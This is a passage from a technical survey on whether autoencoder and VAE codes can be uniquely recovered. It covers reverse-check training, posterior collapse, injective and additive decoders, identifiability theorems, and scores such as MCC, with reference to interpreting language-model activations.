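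Cemgil and colleagues modified VAE training to encode an image, decode the code into a new image, encode that image, and penalize the distance between the two codes. They tested the codes by training a simple classifier on them to recognize digits, then altering pixels slightly to fool it. When pixel values ranged from 0 to 1 and could change by up to 0.1, accuracy was 5.8% for the ordinary VAE and 88.1% for the modified one. Training took about 1.5 times as long, and the generated images were somewhat worse.

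These results show that the encoder became more stable, not that the codes became unique. The added penalty treats the decoder as fixed, so it trains the encoder to invert the decoder but doesn't directly train the decoder to separate codes. The proof that codes come back unchanged without noise therefore assumes that the decoder is already one-to-one.

**Training the decoder to make codes recoverable.** Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, used a reverse check that does change the decoder. They worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network learns to distinguish those images from real ones. They gave the generator a code c in addition to the random numbers. An ordinary GAN's generator is free to ignore c, so they trained another network, Q, to predict c from the image, and trained the generator to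 make this prediction easier. The term they added is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image, which measures how much the image reveals about the code:

I(c; image) ≥ average of log Q(c | image) + H(c)

Here H(c) is the entropy of the code, which measures how uncertain the code is before anyone sees the image. For a code with ten equally likely values, it equals ln 10, or about 2.30. On images of handwritten digits, the bound quickly rose to about 2.30, its maximum, so the image almost always determined the code. In an ordinary GAN, Q could recover little about the code.

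The ten values of c also matched the ten digits, with an error rate of 5%. The added term doesn't require this, because a generator that used c to choose among ten equally common stroke thicknesses could score just as well on that term. The term also applies only to c, so many settings of the other random numbers could still produce the same image.

Chen and colleagues trained two continuous codes, which came to control the digits' slant and width, on values between −1 and 1. When they varied the codes from −2 to 2, the images still changed meaningfully. A decoder can therefore produce sensible outputs for codes outside its training range, but researchers have to check separately whether it does.

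Later work has reused the idea. *Where and What?* (2021) describes the usual implementation as a regression that predicts the code from the generated image, and *VOLTA* (2023) uses the term in an autoencoder.

**Testing new combinations of familiar parts.** Testing every possible code is impractical, so someone has to choose which ones to check. Wiedemer and colleagues encoded two training images and built a new code by taking some slots from each. They decoded the new code, encoded the result and penalized the difference between the two codes. Since the encoder might return the slots in another order, they matched them up before comparing. They added this check to Slot Attention. They also replaced the encoder's random starting point for the slots with a fixed one and used an additive decoder, which draws each slot separately and sums the results. All the scores below are R², and the first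 column measures how well the codes predict the true properties of the shapes.

| Version | Codes, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and reverse check | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, reverse check and fixed start | 0.94 | 0.92 |

On familiar combinations, all four versions scored 0.99 on both measures, so the usual evaluation would not have distinguished them. The reverse check accounts for most of the improvement in the codes. The images were very simple, though, and Wiedemer and colleagues warn that in richer scenes, combining slots at random could produce implausible codes, such as one for an image with two backgrounds.

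### When an activation has one nearest point

Real activations rarely lie exactly on the decoder's surface, the set of all points it can output. Even an injective decoder can then have several equally good codes for one activation, as with the centre of the circle. Hauschultz and colleagues use reach to determine when such ties are impossible. The reach of a surface is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the surface has only one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because the only point with ties is the centre, which is at distance 1 from the circle. A flat surface has infinite reach.

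A single tight bend can make the reach of a whole surface small, so they also define a local version. For a point a on the surface, compare it with every other surface point b and take the smallest value of

‖a − b‖² / (2 × length of the part of b − a perpendicular to the surface at a)

On the circle, let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). The squared distance is 4 and the perpendicular part has length 2, so the value is 4/(2 × 2) = 1. Every other b also gives 1. On other surfaces, the value is small where the surface bends sharply or passes close to another part of itself.

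If g(z) is the nearest surface point to x and the reconstruction error is below the local reach at g(z), no other point on the surface is equally close. If the decoder is also injective, z is the only best code for x. Both conditions are necessary for this argument. Hauschultz and colleagues point out that a decoder that isn't injective automatically has areas without unique codes. The result covers every allowed code, including those the encoder never uses, because the surface contains the outputs for all of them.

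This test is harder to apply to a trained autoencoder. The encoder may not return the nearest point. *A manifold learning perspective on representation learning* (2021) argues that an encoder can only approximate the best code and may give arbitrary results for outliers. The local reach also has to be estimated from a sample of surface points, and the estimate can be too large but never too small. An activation that fails the test therefore lacks the guarantee, but one that passes might lack it too.

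Hauschultz and colleagues added a training penalty for reconstruction errors that exceed the local reach, and tested it on 5,000 images of the digits 2, 4 and 8, each compressed to two numbers. The share of images within the estimated reach rose considerably, while reconstruction became only slightly worse. The method currently takes too much computation to train large models.

### Many autoencoders with the same loss

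Suppose every activation does have a unique code under a given decoder. A different autoencoder could still assign different codes and reconstruct equally well, as the two weather models did. In general, for any invertible map h on the codes, the pair

f′(x) = h(f(x)) and g′(z) = g(h⁻¹(z))

has the same reconstructions as f and g, and therefore the same loss, however good or bad it was. Such a change is a reparametrisation. The map h can be much stranger than a sum and a difference. It could swap the codes of two particular comments, one friendly and one hostile, and leave all the others alone. A neural network would be unlikely to learn such a swap, but the reconstruction loss wouldn't penalize it.

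Reparametrisation doesn't change how many codes decode to the same activation. If several codes decode to x under g, then h maps them to equally many codes that decode to x under g′. If f(g(z)) = z for every code z, the new encoder and decoder also return every code unchanged. So an autoencoder whose codes are vectors of real numbers has infinitely many equivalents, even if it recovers every activation and every code perfectly.

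If two autoencoders reconstruct all the data perfectly, the codes they assign to the data can differ only by a reparametrisation. Suppose (f, g) and (f′, g′) are two such autoencoders, and let h(z) = f′(g(z)). For any activation x in the data, h(f(x)) = f′(g(f(x))) = f′(x), so h converts the first autoencoder's codes into the second's. The map f(g′(z)) converts them back. Lachapelle and colleagues use the same construction to compare learned codes with the true factors behind the data. They decode a learned code, then apply the inverse of the true decoder.

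The remaining freedom depends on which maps h the method allows. Joshi and colleagues analyze this for a linear autoencoder trained on differences between a language model's activations for pairs of texts. They assume that the activations encode concepts linearly, that different concept changes produce different activation changes, and that the data are varied enough. Under these assumptions, and without a sparsity constraint, the learned codes equal the true concept changes multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix. This matrix can mix every concept into every entry of the code, so even unlimited data and perfect reconstruction wouldn't make the entries readable.

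To narrow the choice of code, a method has to rule out some of the invertible maps h that could be applied to it. It can restrict the decoder so that g(h⁻¹(z)) is not allowed for most h, or it can penalize codes that lack some property, for example by penalizing those with many non-zero entries. Reconstruction alone can't narrow the choice even when the encoder is invertible, as in some methods that align activations with a causal model, because every invertible encoder reconstructs perfectly when paired with its inverse.

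## Variational autoencoders whose decoders ignore the code

The training objective of a variational autoencoder (VAE) combines a reconstruction term with a penalty on the code, but it doesn't always prevent posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores the code.

### The variational objective

A VAE treats each activation x as the result of a random process. The process first draws a code z from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution for each entry of z. The decoder then turns z into a probability distribution p(x | z) over activations, and x is drawn from that distribution. The probability of an activation, p(x), is the average of p(x | z) over codes drawn from the prior.

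Training aims to make the observed data as probable as possible, but averaging over all codes is usually too expensive. The encoder therefore returns an approximate posterior q(z | x), a distribution over the codes that could plausibly have produced x. It is usually normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry. Training samples a code from it as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and maximizes

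ELBO(x) = average of log p(x | z) over q − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction term. If the decoder's distribution is normal with mean g(z) and fixed variance s, this term equals the average of −‖x − g(z)‖²/(2s) over the sampled codes, plus a constant. It therefore penalizes squared error, as an ordinary autoencoder's loss does.

The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For one normal entry, it is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). This is about 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but the entry then contains no information about x.

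ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, give the identity behind the name:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

The last term is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). The two are equal when the encoder returns the true posterior p(z | x). With such an encoder, maximizing the ELBO is the same as maximizing log p(x), so a decoder that ignores the code reaches the same ELBO as one that uses it if both make the data equally probable.

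### Fitting the data without the code

Suppose an activation is a single number, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the code is also 0 or 1 with equal prior probability. One decoder copies the code. Another ignores it and always gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. With the best encoder for each decoder, the scores are:

| Decoder | Reconstruction term | KL penalty | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
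| Copies the code | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Ignores the code | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The reconstruction term is better by ln 2, or about 0.69, when the decoder uses the code than when it ignores it, but the penalty is larger by the same amount. Both decoders match the data distribution exactly, so the objective has the same value for both.

An ordinary autoencoder trained on squared error has no such tie. Without the code, its best output would be 0.5, which is wrong every time. The VAE's second decoder doesn't reconstruct its input either, so the proof that perfect reconstruction keeps codes distinct doesn't apply to it, but it can represent the variation in the data as randomness in its own output.

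The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a weight β, which breaks the tie. With β = 0.2, the decoder that copies the code scores −0.14 and the one that ignores it still scores −0.69. With β = 2, the copying decoder scores −1.39, which is lower than the other decoder's score.

The variance of the decoder's output can have a similar effect. Let x be a single number with mean 0 and variance v, and let the decoder output wz plus normal noise with variance s. The model's outputs then have variance w² + s. If training can adjust s, every combination with w² + s = v fits the data equally well, including w = 0, where the decoder ignores the code. If s is fixed above v, the outputs already vary too much and w = 0 is the best choice. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of this threshold, in which collapse occurs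 when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most.

Decoders that produce text or images piece by piece are especially prone to ignoring the code, because they can predict each word or pixel from the earlier ones. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) argues that, in a standard VAE, such a decoder will use the code only if the decoder's capacity is sufficiently restricted. The decoder in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) was a PixelCNN, a network that predicts pixels one at a time. The code was useful there because the decoder had access to only a small neighbourhood of earlier pixels. On handwritten digits, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 87.55 without a code and 79.48 with one, and the KL term was 10.60.

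### Posterior collapse and the equivalence theorem

Wang and colleagues say that the posterior collapses when p(z | x) = p(z) for the data at hand. Observing x then reveals nothing about which code produced it. They call the latent variable non-identifiable when p(x | z) is the same for every z. Their theorem is that, for a given dataset and a given trained decoder, each of these conditions implies the other. The proof applies Bayes' theorem in both directions:

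1. Suppose p(x | z) is the same number c for every code. Its average over the prior, p(x), is then also c. Bayes' theorem gives p(z | x) = p(z) × c / c = p(z), so the posterior has collapsed.
2. Suppose instead that p(z | x) = p(z). Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives p(x | z) = p(x) × p(z | x) / p(z) = p(x) for every code the prior allows. The right-hand side doesn't contain z, so the likelihood is the same for every code.

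This is the extreme case of the earlier result about codes in one fibre.

The proof doesn't involve the encoder, the ELBO or neural networks. If the exact posterior equals the prior, a better encoder would only approximate the prior more closely. Many earlier explanations had instead attributed the ignored code to the KL penalty, the approximate posterior or the optimizer. Wang and colleagues give an example from probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical linear model, in which they fit a model with two code entries to data generated from only one. In one of the best-fitting solutions, the first entry has no effect on the output, so its posterior equals its prior even with exact inference.

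They also describe a clustering model with more than one optimal solution. The code is a cluster label, 1 or 2. Each label has a normal distribution over an intermediate vector, which a flexible network maps to the data. The data are 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. In one solution, each label corresponds to one cluster. In another, both labels have the same normal distribution, and the network maps it to both clusters. The data are equally probable under both, but in the second the label carries no information about the point.

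Wang and colleagues acknowledge that inference can also cause collapse, because an encoder with too restrictive a family of distributions can return the prior even when the exact posterior is informative. The theorem doesn't explain why training should reach the collapsed solution when an equally good one exists.

Two other papers are compatible with the theorem because they describe how training reaches a state that it characterizes. *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (2019) points out that codes are mostly noise early in training, so a text decoder learns to rely on the preceding words instead. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, analyses the gradients for a single entry. As its σ approaches 1, the reconstruction gradient can vanish faster than the penalty gradient, which keeps pushing σ towards 1.

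Demisse's remedy is to add less noise to the sampled code while computing the penalty as if the noise were unchanged. With a PixelCNN decoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ordinary VAE scored 3.518 bits per dimension and the modified one 3.494 (lower is better). Of the 512 code entries, 378 had effectively collapsed in the ordinary VAE and none in the modified one. The modified objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on log p(x), so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Still, one could not tell from the ordinary VAE's score, which was close to the best available, that its decoder was ignoring most of the code. *Latent Variable Modelling Using Variational Autoencoders* (2022) recommends testing for this more directly by giving the decoder codes from other inputs and checking whether its output changes.

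### Making the decoder injective

If different codes always give different distributions p(x | z), the decoder can't ignore the code. Wang and colleagues build this property into the network of their latent-identifiable VAE.

The main component is a Brenier map, the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, the convex function T(u) = u²/2 + u⁴/4 has the slope u + u³, which always increases, so no two inputs share a slope. In more dimensions, any strictly convex T satisfies

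(∇T(u) − ∇T(v)) · (u − v) > 0

whenever u and v differ, so their gradients can't be equal. Wang and colleagues state the guarantee for convex functions in general, but it needs strict convexity. A convex function with a straight stretch has a constant slope there, and its gradient maps that whole stretch to one value.

They represent T with an input-convex neural network. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using non-negative weights, adds a linear function of the original input, and applies a convex, non-decreasing function. These steps all preserve convexity. The network outputs a single number, whose gradient with respect to the input is the Brenier map.

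The decoder applies one such map to the code, pads the result with zeros until it has as many entries as the data, and applies a second map. The data must therefore have at least as many entries as the code. Wang and colleagues prove that the restricted model can still generate any data distribution that an ordinary VAE can. Training requires gradients of gradients, so the computation per step can grow with the square of the number of parameters instead of in proportion to it.

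They compared this model with an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and two methods that change how the encoder is trained. One measure was the share of active code entries, whose average value varies noticeably from one input to another. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Dataset | Active: VAE | Active: β-VAE (0.2) | Active: latent-identifiable | Fit: VAE | Fit: β-VAE (0.2) | Fit: latent-identifiable |
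|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel (synthetic points) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −6.2 | −6.6 | −6.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −108.2 | −100.4 | −95.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −258.8 | −245.3 | −242.3 |
| Omniglot (characters) | 0.02 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −862.1 | −842.6 | −820.3 |
| Synthetic text | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −46.5 | −39.9 | −40.3 |
| Yahoo (text) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −519.7 | −524.4 | −519.5 |
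| Yelp (text) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −635.9 | −637.3 | −634.2 |

The latent-identifiable VAE had the largest share of active entries on every dataset, sometimes tied with the β-VAE. It also fit the three real image datasets best, but the ordinary VAE fit the pinwheel data best while leaving most of its entries inactive. On Yahoo and Yelp, the best fit came from the lagging VAE, which updates its encoder more often than its decoder, though only 30% of its entries were active on Yahoo and 20% on Yelp.

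### Injective decoders with nearly collapsed posteriors

An injective decoder can still nearly ignore the code, like the earlier one that multiplied an entry by 0.001. For the decoder wz with noise variance s and a standard normal prior, the posterior variance is s/(s + w²). If w is 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior variance is about 0.9999, compared with 1 for the prior. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in the classical linear model by increasing its noise. They sample from the exact posterior, so the encoder can't be the cause.

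An injective decoder doesn't guarantee an informative posterior for every activation. In the earlier circle example, if the noise is equal in all directions, the posterior for the centre equals the prior.

Kinoshita and colleagues therefore replace injectivity with a stronger requirement, that the decoder separate codes by a minimum amount:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≥ L‖z − z′‖

They achieve this by adding L‖z‖²/2 to the convex function, which also makes the function strictly convex. Suppose codes and activations have the same number of entries and the decoder adds normal noise with variance 1. The relative Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of the log prior and the log posterior, is then at least L² times the squared distance between x and g(z), averaged over codes z drawn from the prior. A large enough L can therefore keep this divergence above any chosen value, though extending the result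 to KL divergence requires further assumptions.

They tested this on two clusters of 10,000 points each, centred at (0, 0) and (10, 10). With L = 0, which corresponds to the latent-identifiable VAE, the divergence fell almost to zero when the clusters were spread widely enough to overlap. Larger values of L prevented this. On Fashion-MNIST, raising L from 0 to 1.5 increased the accuracy of the learned clusters from 0.56 to 0.64. At L = 5 the accuracy dropped to 0.12 even though the KL divergence kept rising, so a posterior far from the prior is not necessarily useful.

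Their results also cast some doubt on the original comparison. On the synthetic text, they measured a negative log-likelihood of 56.67 for the latent-identifiable model and 42.56 for the ordinary VAE, so the injective model fit worse. Wang and colleagues had found the reverse. The implementations may differ, but the claim that injectivity does not worsen fit is less well supported than the theorem.

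*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a second reconstruction loss instead of using a special architecture. This loss is the reverse check from code to activation and back, and here it trains the decoder as well as the encoder.

When Song and colleagues ran the latent-identifiable VAE on Fashion-MNIST, only 42% of the code's entries were active, against the 100% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Song and colleagues used a single normal prior instead of a mixture. Their own method activated 41% of entries with the standard KL penalty and 95% with a tenth of that penalty. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, both methods activated every entry, but the average KL divergence was about 64 for their method and 308 for the latent-identifiable VAE. They prefer the lower figure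 because codes drawn from the prior are then more likely to resemble the codes used in training. Their guarantee requires both reconstruction losses to be small, which they say can be hard to achieve in practice.

An injective decoder also doesn't determine which of several equivalent models training will find. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their model's parameters and codes are jointly identifiable. Letzelter and colleagues assume an injective decoder in their model of patients' health, and they likewise get a unique solution (up to the order of the patient groups) only when the decoder is held fixed. They note that with a learned decoder, the codes would be determined only up to an unknown invertible linear map and shift, even under further assumptions.

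## Restrictions on the decoder that make codes recoverable

Even when the decoder is injective, infinitely many models reconstruct equally well. Lachapelle and colleagues describe two ways to narrow the choice: limiting the decoders that training may use, or limiting the distribution of the codes. Most of the theorems below assume an injective decoder, so they address reparametrisation but do little about fibres.

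### Why independent factors are not enough

One might hope to settle on a code by requiring its entries to be statistically independent, so that knowing one entry reveals nothing about the others. This fails for the most common prior. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent standard normal factors, and replace them with

(z1 − z2)/√2 and (z1 + z2)/√2

This rotates every code by 45 degrees. Both new entries have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which implies independence for normal variables like these. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) uses rotations to illustrate why an ordinary VAE can't be identified. If the decoder first reverses the rotation, the distribution of the data stays the same, but each activation has a different code.

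Non-normal factors are easier to recover if the decoder is linear. Suppose two factors are each +1 or −1, decided by separate coin flips. After a 45-degree rotation, one entry is always 0 and the other is 1.41 or −1.41, so the entries are no longer independent. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence by searching for the rotation that makes the entries as independent as possible. It can recover the original factors if at most one of them is normal.

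A nonlinear decoder takes this advantage away. In *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence alone never identifies the factors behind a general nonlinear decoder. One can see why with two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1:

1. Replace each factor with the standard normal value at the same percentile, so that 0.84 becomes 1 and 0.50 becomes 0.
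2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees.
3. Turn each entry back into a percentile.

The code (0.84, 0.50) becomes (0.76, 0.76). The new entries are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each mixes both factors. All three steps are reversible, so a nonlinear decoder can undo them and reconstruct the data as well as before.

### Decoders that add up separate parts

An additive decoder, like the one that Wiedemer and colleagues used, adds up separate functions of blocks of the code:

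g(z) = g₁(block 1) + g₂(block 2) + …

For a picture of two balls on a black background, each block could hold one ball's position. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the true process has this form too, with the same blocks, and that the code has exactly as many entries as there are true factors. They also assume that both decoders are smooth with smooth inverses, that each block's decoder is injective, and that the factors' values form a connected region. If the true decoder is nonlinear enough and reconstruction is perfect, each learned block is then an invertible function of exactly one true block. The factors don't have to be independent. The order of the blocks and the coordinates inside each one remain free, so a model might store a ball's position along tilted axes.

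The reason is easiest to see with two blocks of one entry each. Write the true factors as functions v1 and v2 of the learned code (z1, z2). Perfect reconstruction means that

ĝ₁(z1) + ĝ₂(z2) = g₁(v1) + g₂(v2)

where ĝ is the learned decoder. Differentiate both sides with respect to z1 and then z2. The left side becomes zero, because neither term contains both entries. The right side becomes

g₁″ · (∂v1/∂z1)(∂v1/∂z2) + g₁′ · ∂²v1/∂z1∂z2 + g₂″ · (∂v2/∂z1)(∂v2/∂z2) + g₂′ · ∂²v2/∂z1∂z2

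Here g₁′, g₁″, g₂′ and g₂″ are vectors with one number for each entry of the activation. "Nonlinear enough" means that these four vectors are linearly independent, so the sum can be zero only if every coefficient is zero. In particular, (∂v1/∂z1)(∂v1/∂z2) = 0, so at any point the first true factor changes with only one of the learned entries. Because the region is connected, this factor cannot depend on z1 in one part of the data and z2 in another.

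The argument fails for a linear decoder because g₁″ and g₂″ are zero. An SAE's decoder is additive, since it sums the contributions of separate entries, but it is also linear. The theorem therefore does not apply to SAEs, which rely on sparsity instead.

Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive and non-additive decoders on small images of two balls. They scored the codes against the true positions, with 100 as the maximum, and averaged over 10 runs:

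| What varies in the images | Non-additive | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Full positions, independent | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Full positions, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of decoder had very small reconstruction errors, so the difference between them was hard to see from the loss. In the heights-only data, no training image showed both balls in the upper half. On images with both balls there, the additive decoder scored 89.5 and the non-additive one 73.7.

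The theory also predicts this second result. If an additive decoder correctly decodes every block value seen in training, it also correctly decodes new combinations of those values that the encoder never produced. This would make some edits trustworthy, such as replacing one block with the same block from another real code, as long as the combination makes sense. But Lachapelle and colleagues left out images in which one ball hides part of the other, because an additive decoder can't represent them.

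An additive decoder can still map many codes to one activation, as z1 + z2 does. The theorem rules this out by assumption, then rules out reparametrisations that mix blocks. Language-model activations seem to fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. Researchers often treat an activation as a sum of contributions from features, but usually a linear sum, which doesn't meet the nonlinearity condition. When every block has one entry, that condition also requires at least two activation entries for each factor. An activation with 4,096 entries could then have at most 2,048 factors, but under the superposition hypothesis there are more features than neurons.

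### Piecewise affine and polynomial decoders

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. A piecewise affine map uses a different matrix and constant in each region of its input space, and every network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise affine. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) pair such a decoder with a Gaussian mixture prior, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions. They prove that the distribution of the data then determines the distribution of the codes up to an affine map. Under stronger conditions on the decoder, it also determines the decoder, and a further condition on the mixture leaves only the order, scale and shift of the latent coordinates undetermined.

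If two such models produce the same data, their priors must match, up to an affine transformation, on any small patch of the data where both decoders are affine and each point has only one code. A Gaussian mixture's density is analytic, so its values on any small region determine it everywhere, and the priors therefore match everywhere under the same transformation. Finding a suitable patch requires something like weak injectivity, which Sola and colleagues assume when they apply this result.

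The result of Kivva and colleagues is compatible with Khemakhem and colleagues' proof that every model whose prior is the same for all data is unidentifiable, although the two seem to conflict. Khemakhem and colleagues require the data to determine the model exactly, while Kivva and colleagues restrict the decoder to piecewise affine functions and recover the codes only up to an affine map. This weaker result covers a standard normal prior, which is a mixture with one component, but it still allows the rotation from the start of this section because a rotation is an affine map.

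The guarantee needs the two data distributions to match exactly, and this may matter a lot in practice. Rotating each code around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre leaves a standard normal prior unchanged, but this twist isn't affine. A ReLU network can't perform the twist exactly, but with enough linear pieces it can approximate it as closely as we like. Two decoders could therefore produce almost the same data from codes that are not even approximately affine versions of each other, and a finite dataset might not be enough to tell them apart.

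Conversely, exact identifiability can fail while the remaining ambiguity is tiny. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study p yes-or-no observations, such as answers to test questions. The probability of each "yes" is a known function of a weighted sum of the latent entries, and the latent distribution is almost unrestricted. For nearly every set of weights, other weights nearby give exactly the same data if the latent distribution changes to compensate. However, the largest difference between such equivalent weights, ignoring rotations, shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. The result doesn't cover real-valued activations, but it suggests asking how much equivalent models differ, not only whether more than one exists.

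Kivva and colleagues' theorem also applies only to models that fit the distribution of the data, and an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct doesn't have to fit it. Sola and colleagues address this by adding a loss that pushes the encoder's codes towards a Gaussian mixture.

For polynomial decoders, perfect reconstruction can be enough to recover the codes, again up to an affine map. Sola and colleagues cite work by Ahuja and colleagues (2023) on this case. An example shows why the degree matters. Let the true decoder be g(v) = (v, v², v³), and the learned decoder use polynomials of degree at most 3. If v is a function of the learned code z, perfect reconstruction makes v, v² and v³ polynomials in z of degree at most 3. But v³ has three times the degree of v, so v must have degree 1, which gives v = az + b.

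If the decoder were allowed degree 6 instead, the substitution v = z² would also work on data where v is positive, and the codes would no longer be affine transformations of the true latent values. The maximum degree therefore has to be known in advance.

A piecewise affine or polynomial decoder can still map many codes to one activation. The ReLU is piecewise affine and sends every negative input to zero, and the polynomial z² sends z and −z to the same value. Both restrictions rule out curved reparametrisations of the codes but still allow affine ones, which can mix every factor into every entry. For language models, a Gaussian mixture is a mild assumption about the codes, since a mixture with enough components can approximate any distribution. A particular form for the decoder is harder to justify, because nobody knows that activations depend on their underlying factors in a piecewise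 affine way, let alone through a polynomial of a particular degree.

### Using an extra observation

An auxiliary variable, u, is observed alongside each data point. It might be a class label or the time of a measurement. In the identifiable VAE of Khemakhem and colleagues, the prior depends on u. The model assumes that the code entries are independent once u is known, that their distributions come from a standard family, and that the decoder is injective.

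This rules out the rotation because the rotated codes must be independent for every value of u. Suppose both factors have variance 1 under label A, while under label B the first has variance 4 and the second stays at 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 under A but (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 under B, so the rotated codes violate the assumption. If the labels changed only the means, the covariance would be zero under both and the rotation would still be allowed. Khemakhem and colleagues find that when more than the means change, the true factors can often be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each entry. If only the means change, an unknown linear mixture may remain.

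The identifiable VAE assumes that no two codes decode to the same activation, and it rules out most reparametrisations of the code. It needs an auxiliary variable, which is easy to find for language models because a researcher usually knows a text's language, source or topic. But according to Kivva and colleagues, this variable must take at least one more value than there are code entries, so a code with 1,000 entries would need at least 1,001 different labels. The assumption that code entries are independent given the label is probably the bigger problem, since sarcasm and hostility, for example, are likely to occur together even among comments from a single forum.

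### Decoders that nearly preserve distances

Nelson and colleagues restrict how much the decoder stretches or shrinks distances. For codes z and z′ that are close together, they require

‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖

When L = 0, the decoder preserves small distances exactly. Suppose two training runs have such decoders and give the same outputs. In both runs, the distance between two outputs, measured along the decoder's surface, equals the distance between their codes, so the codes from one run must be a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the codes from the other.

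When L is positive, the codes differ by at most

ε = c × √(2L + L²) × Δ

after the best rotation, reflection and shift, where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The square root makes this a demanding condition. It is about 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so reducing the distortion tenfold reduces the bound only about threefold.

This result only requires the runs to give the same outputs, which needn't be accurate reconstructions. Recovering the true factors takes three more assumptions:

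- **Perfect reconstruction.** The learned decoder must reproduce the data exactly.
- **A true process that nearly preserves distances.** The first argument then applies to the learned decoder and the true one, so the codes are close to a rotated copy of the factors.
- **Independent, non-normal factors.** Linear ICA can then find the rotation, which leaves only order and sign.

Nelson and colleagues tested the first part on pairs of autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. Their decoders used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a fraction α instead of replacing them with zero. With three layers, the distortion factor 1 + L is at most 1/α³, or 8 for α = 0.5. As the theory predicts, codes from separate runs agreed better when the decoders distorted distances less.

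They also applied ICA to the codes of ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets. One score, modularity, measures how far each code entry represents a single true factor. On average, ICA raised modularity from 0.39 to 0.65. A β-VAE, a model meant to separate factors, scored 0.59. On photographs of a real robot arm, ICA raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44. They used the true factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case figures.

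Requiring the output to change whenever the code changes slightly restricts fibres as well as reparametrisation, unlike the other restrictions. The decoder can't ignore an entry of the code or let a small change in one entry cancel a small change in another. But because the requirement applies only to nearby codes, distant codes can still decode to the same activation. The decoder (cos z, sin z) preserves small distances along the circle, but if z runs from 0 to 720 degrees, codes 360 degrees apart give the same output. A requirement that distances be preserved in this way for all pairs of codes would prevent this.

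Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance condition is difficult to test. For language models, it would mean that a given change in one factor moves the activation by about the same amount in every context, and that different factors move it in nearly perpendicular directions. If there are more factors than activation entries, no smooth decoder can satisfy the condition for all codes, though one might satisfy it for a restricted set, such as sparse codes.

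The measurements on a language model are mixed. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average gap between their representations was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation space after reordering entries, 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. They call the linear alignment excellent, but the gap for one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, was only 0.036. ICA, which is computed without comparing the two models, reduced the gap to 0.202, a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation and rescaling. These figures describe the language models' own representations, and an autoencoder trained on those representations could be more or less consistent.

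### How to score recovery, and how the scores mislead

Experiments with known factors need a number for how well the codes recover them. Three scores are common:

- The **mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** pairs each factor with a different code entry, choosing the pairs that correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations.
- **R²** is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on the codes can predict.
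- **DCI disentanglement** trains a predictor for each factor and checks whether each code entry matters for only one of them.

The sum-and-difference weather code has a perfect R² because a linear regression can recover temperature and humidity from it. MCC, by contrast, is meant to penalise codes that mix factors this way.

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on codes they computed directly from known factors. They did no training, so a misleading result could only come from the score.

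If a code copies only one of ten independent factors, its MCC is still 1, because MCC averages only over matched pairs and so leaves out the nine missing factors. R² is about 0.1, which is much more informative.

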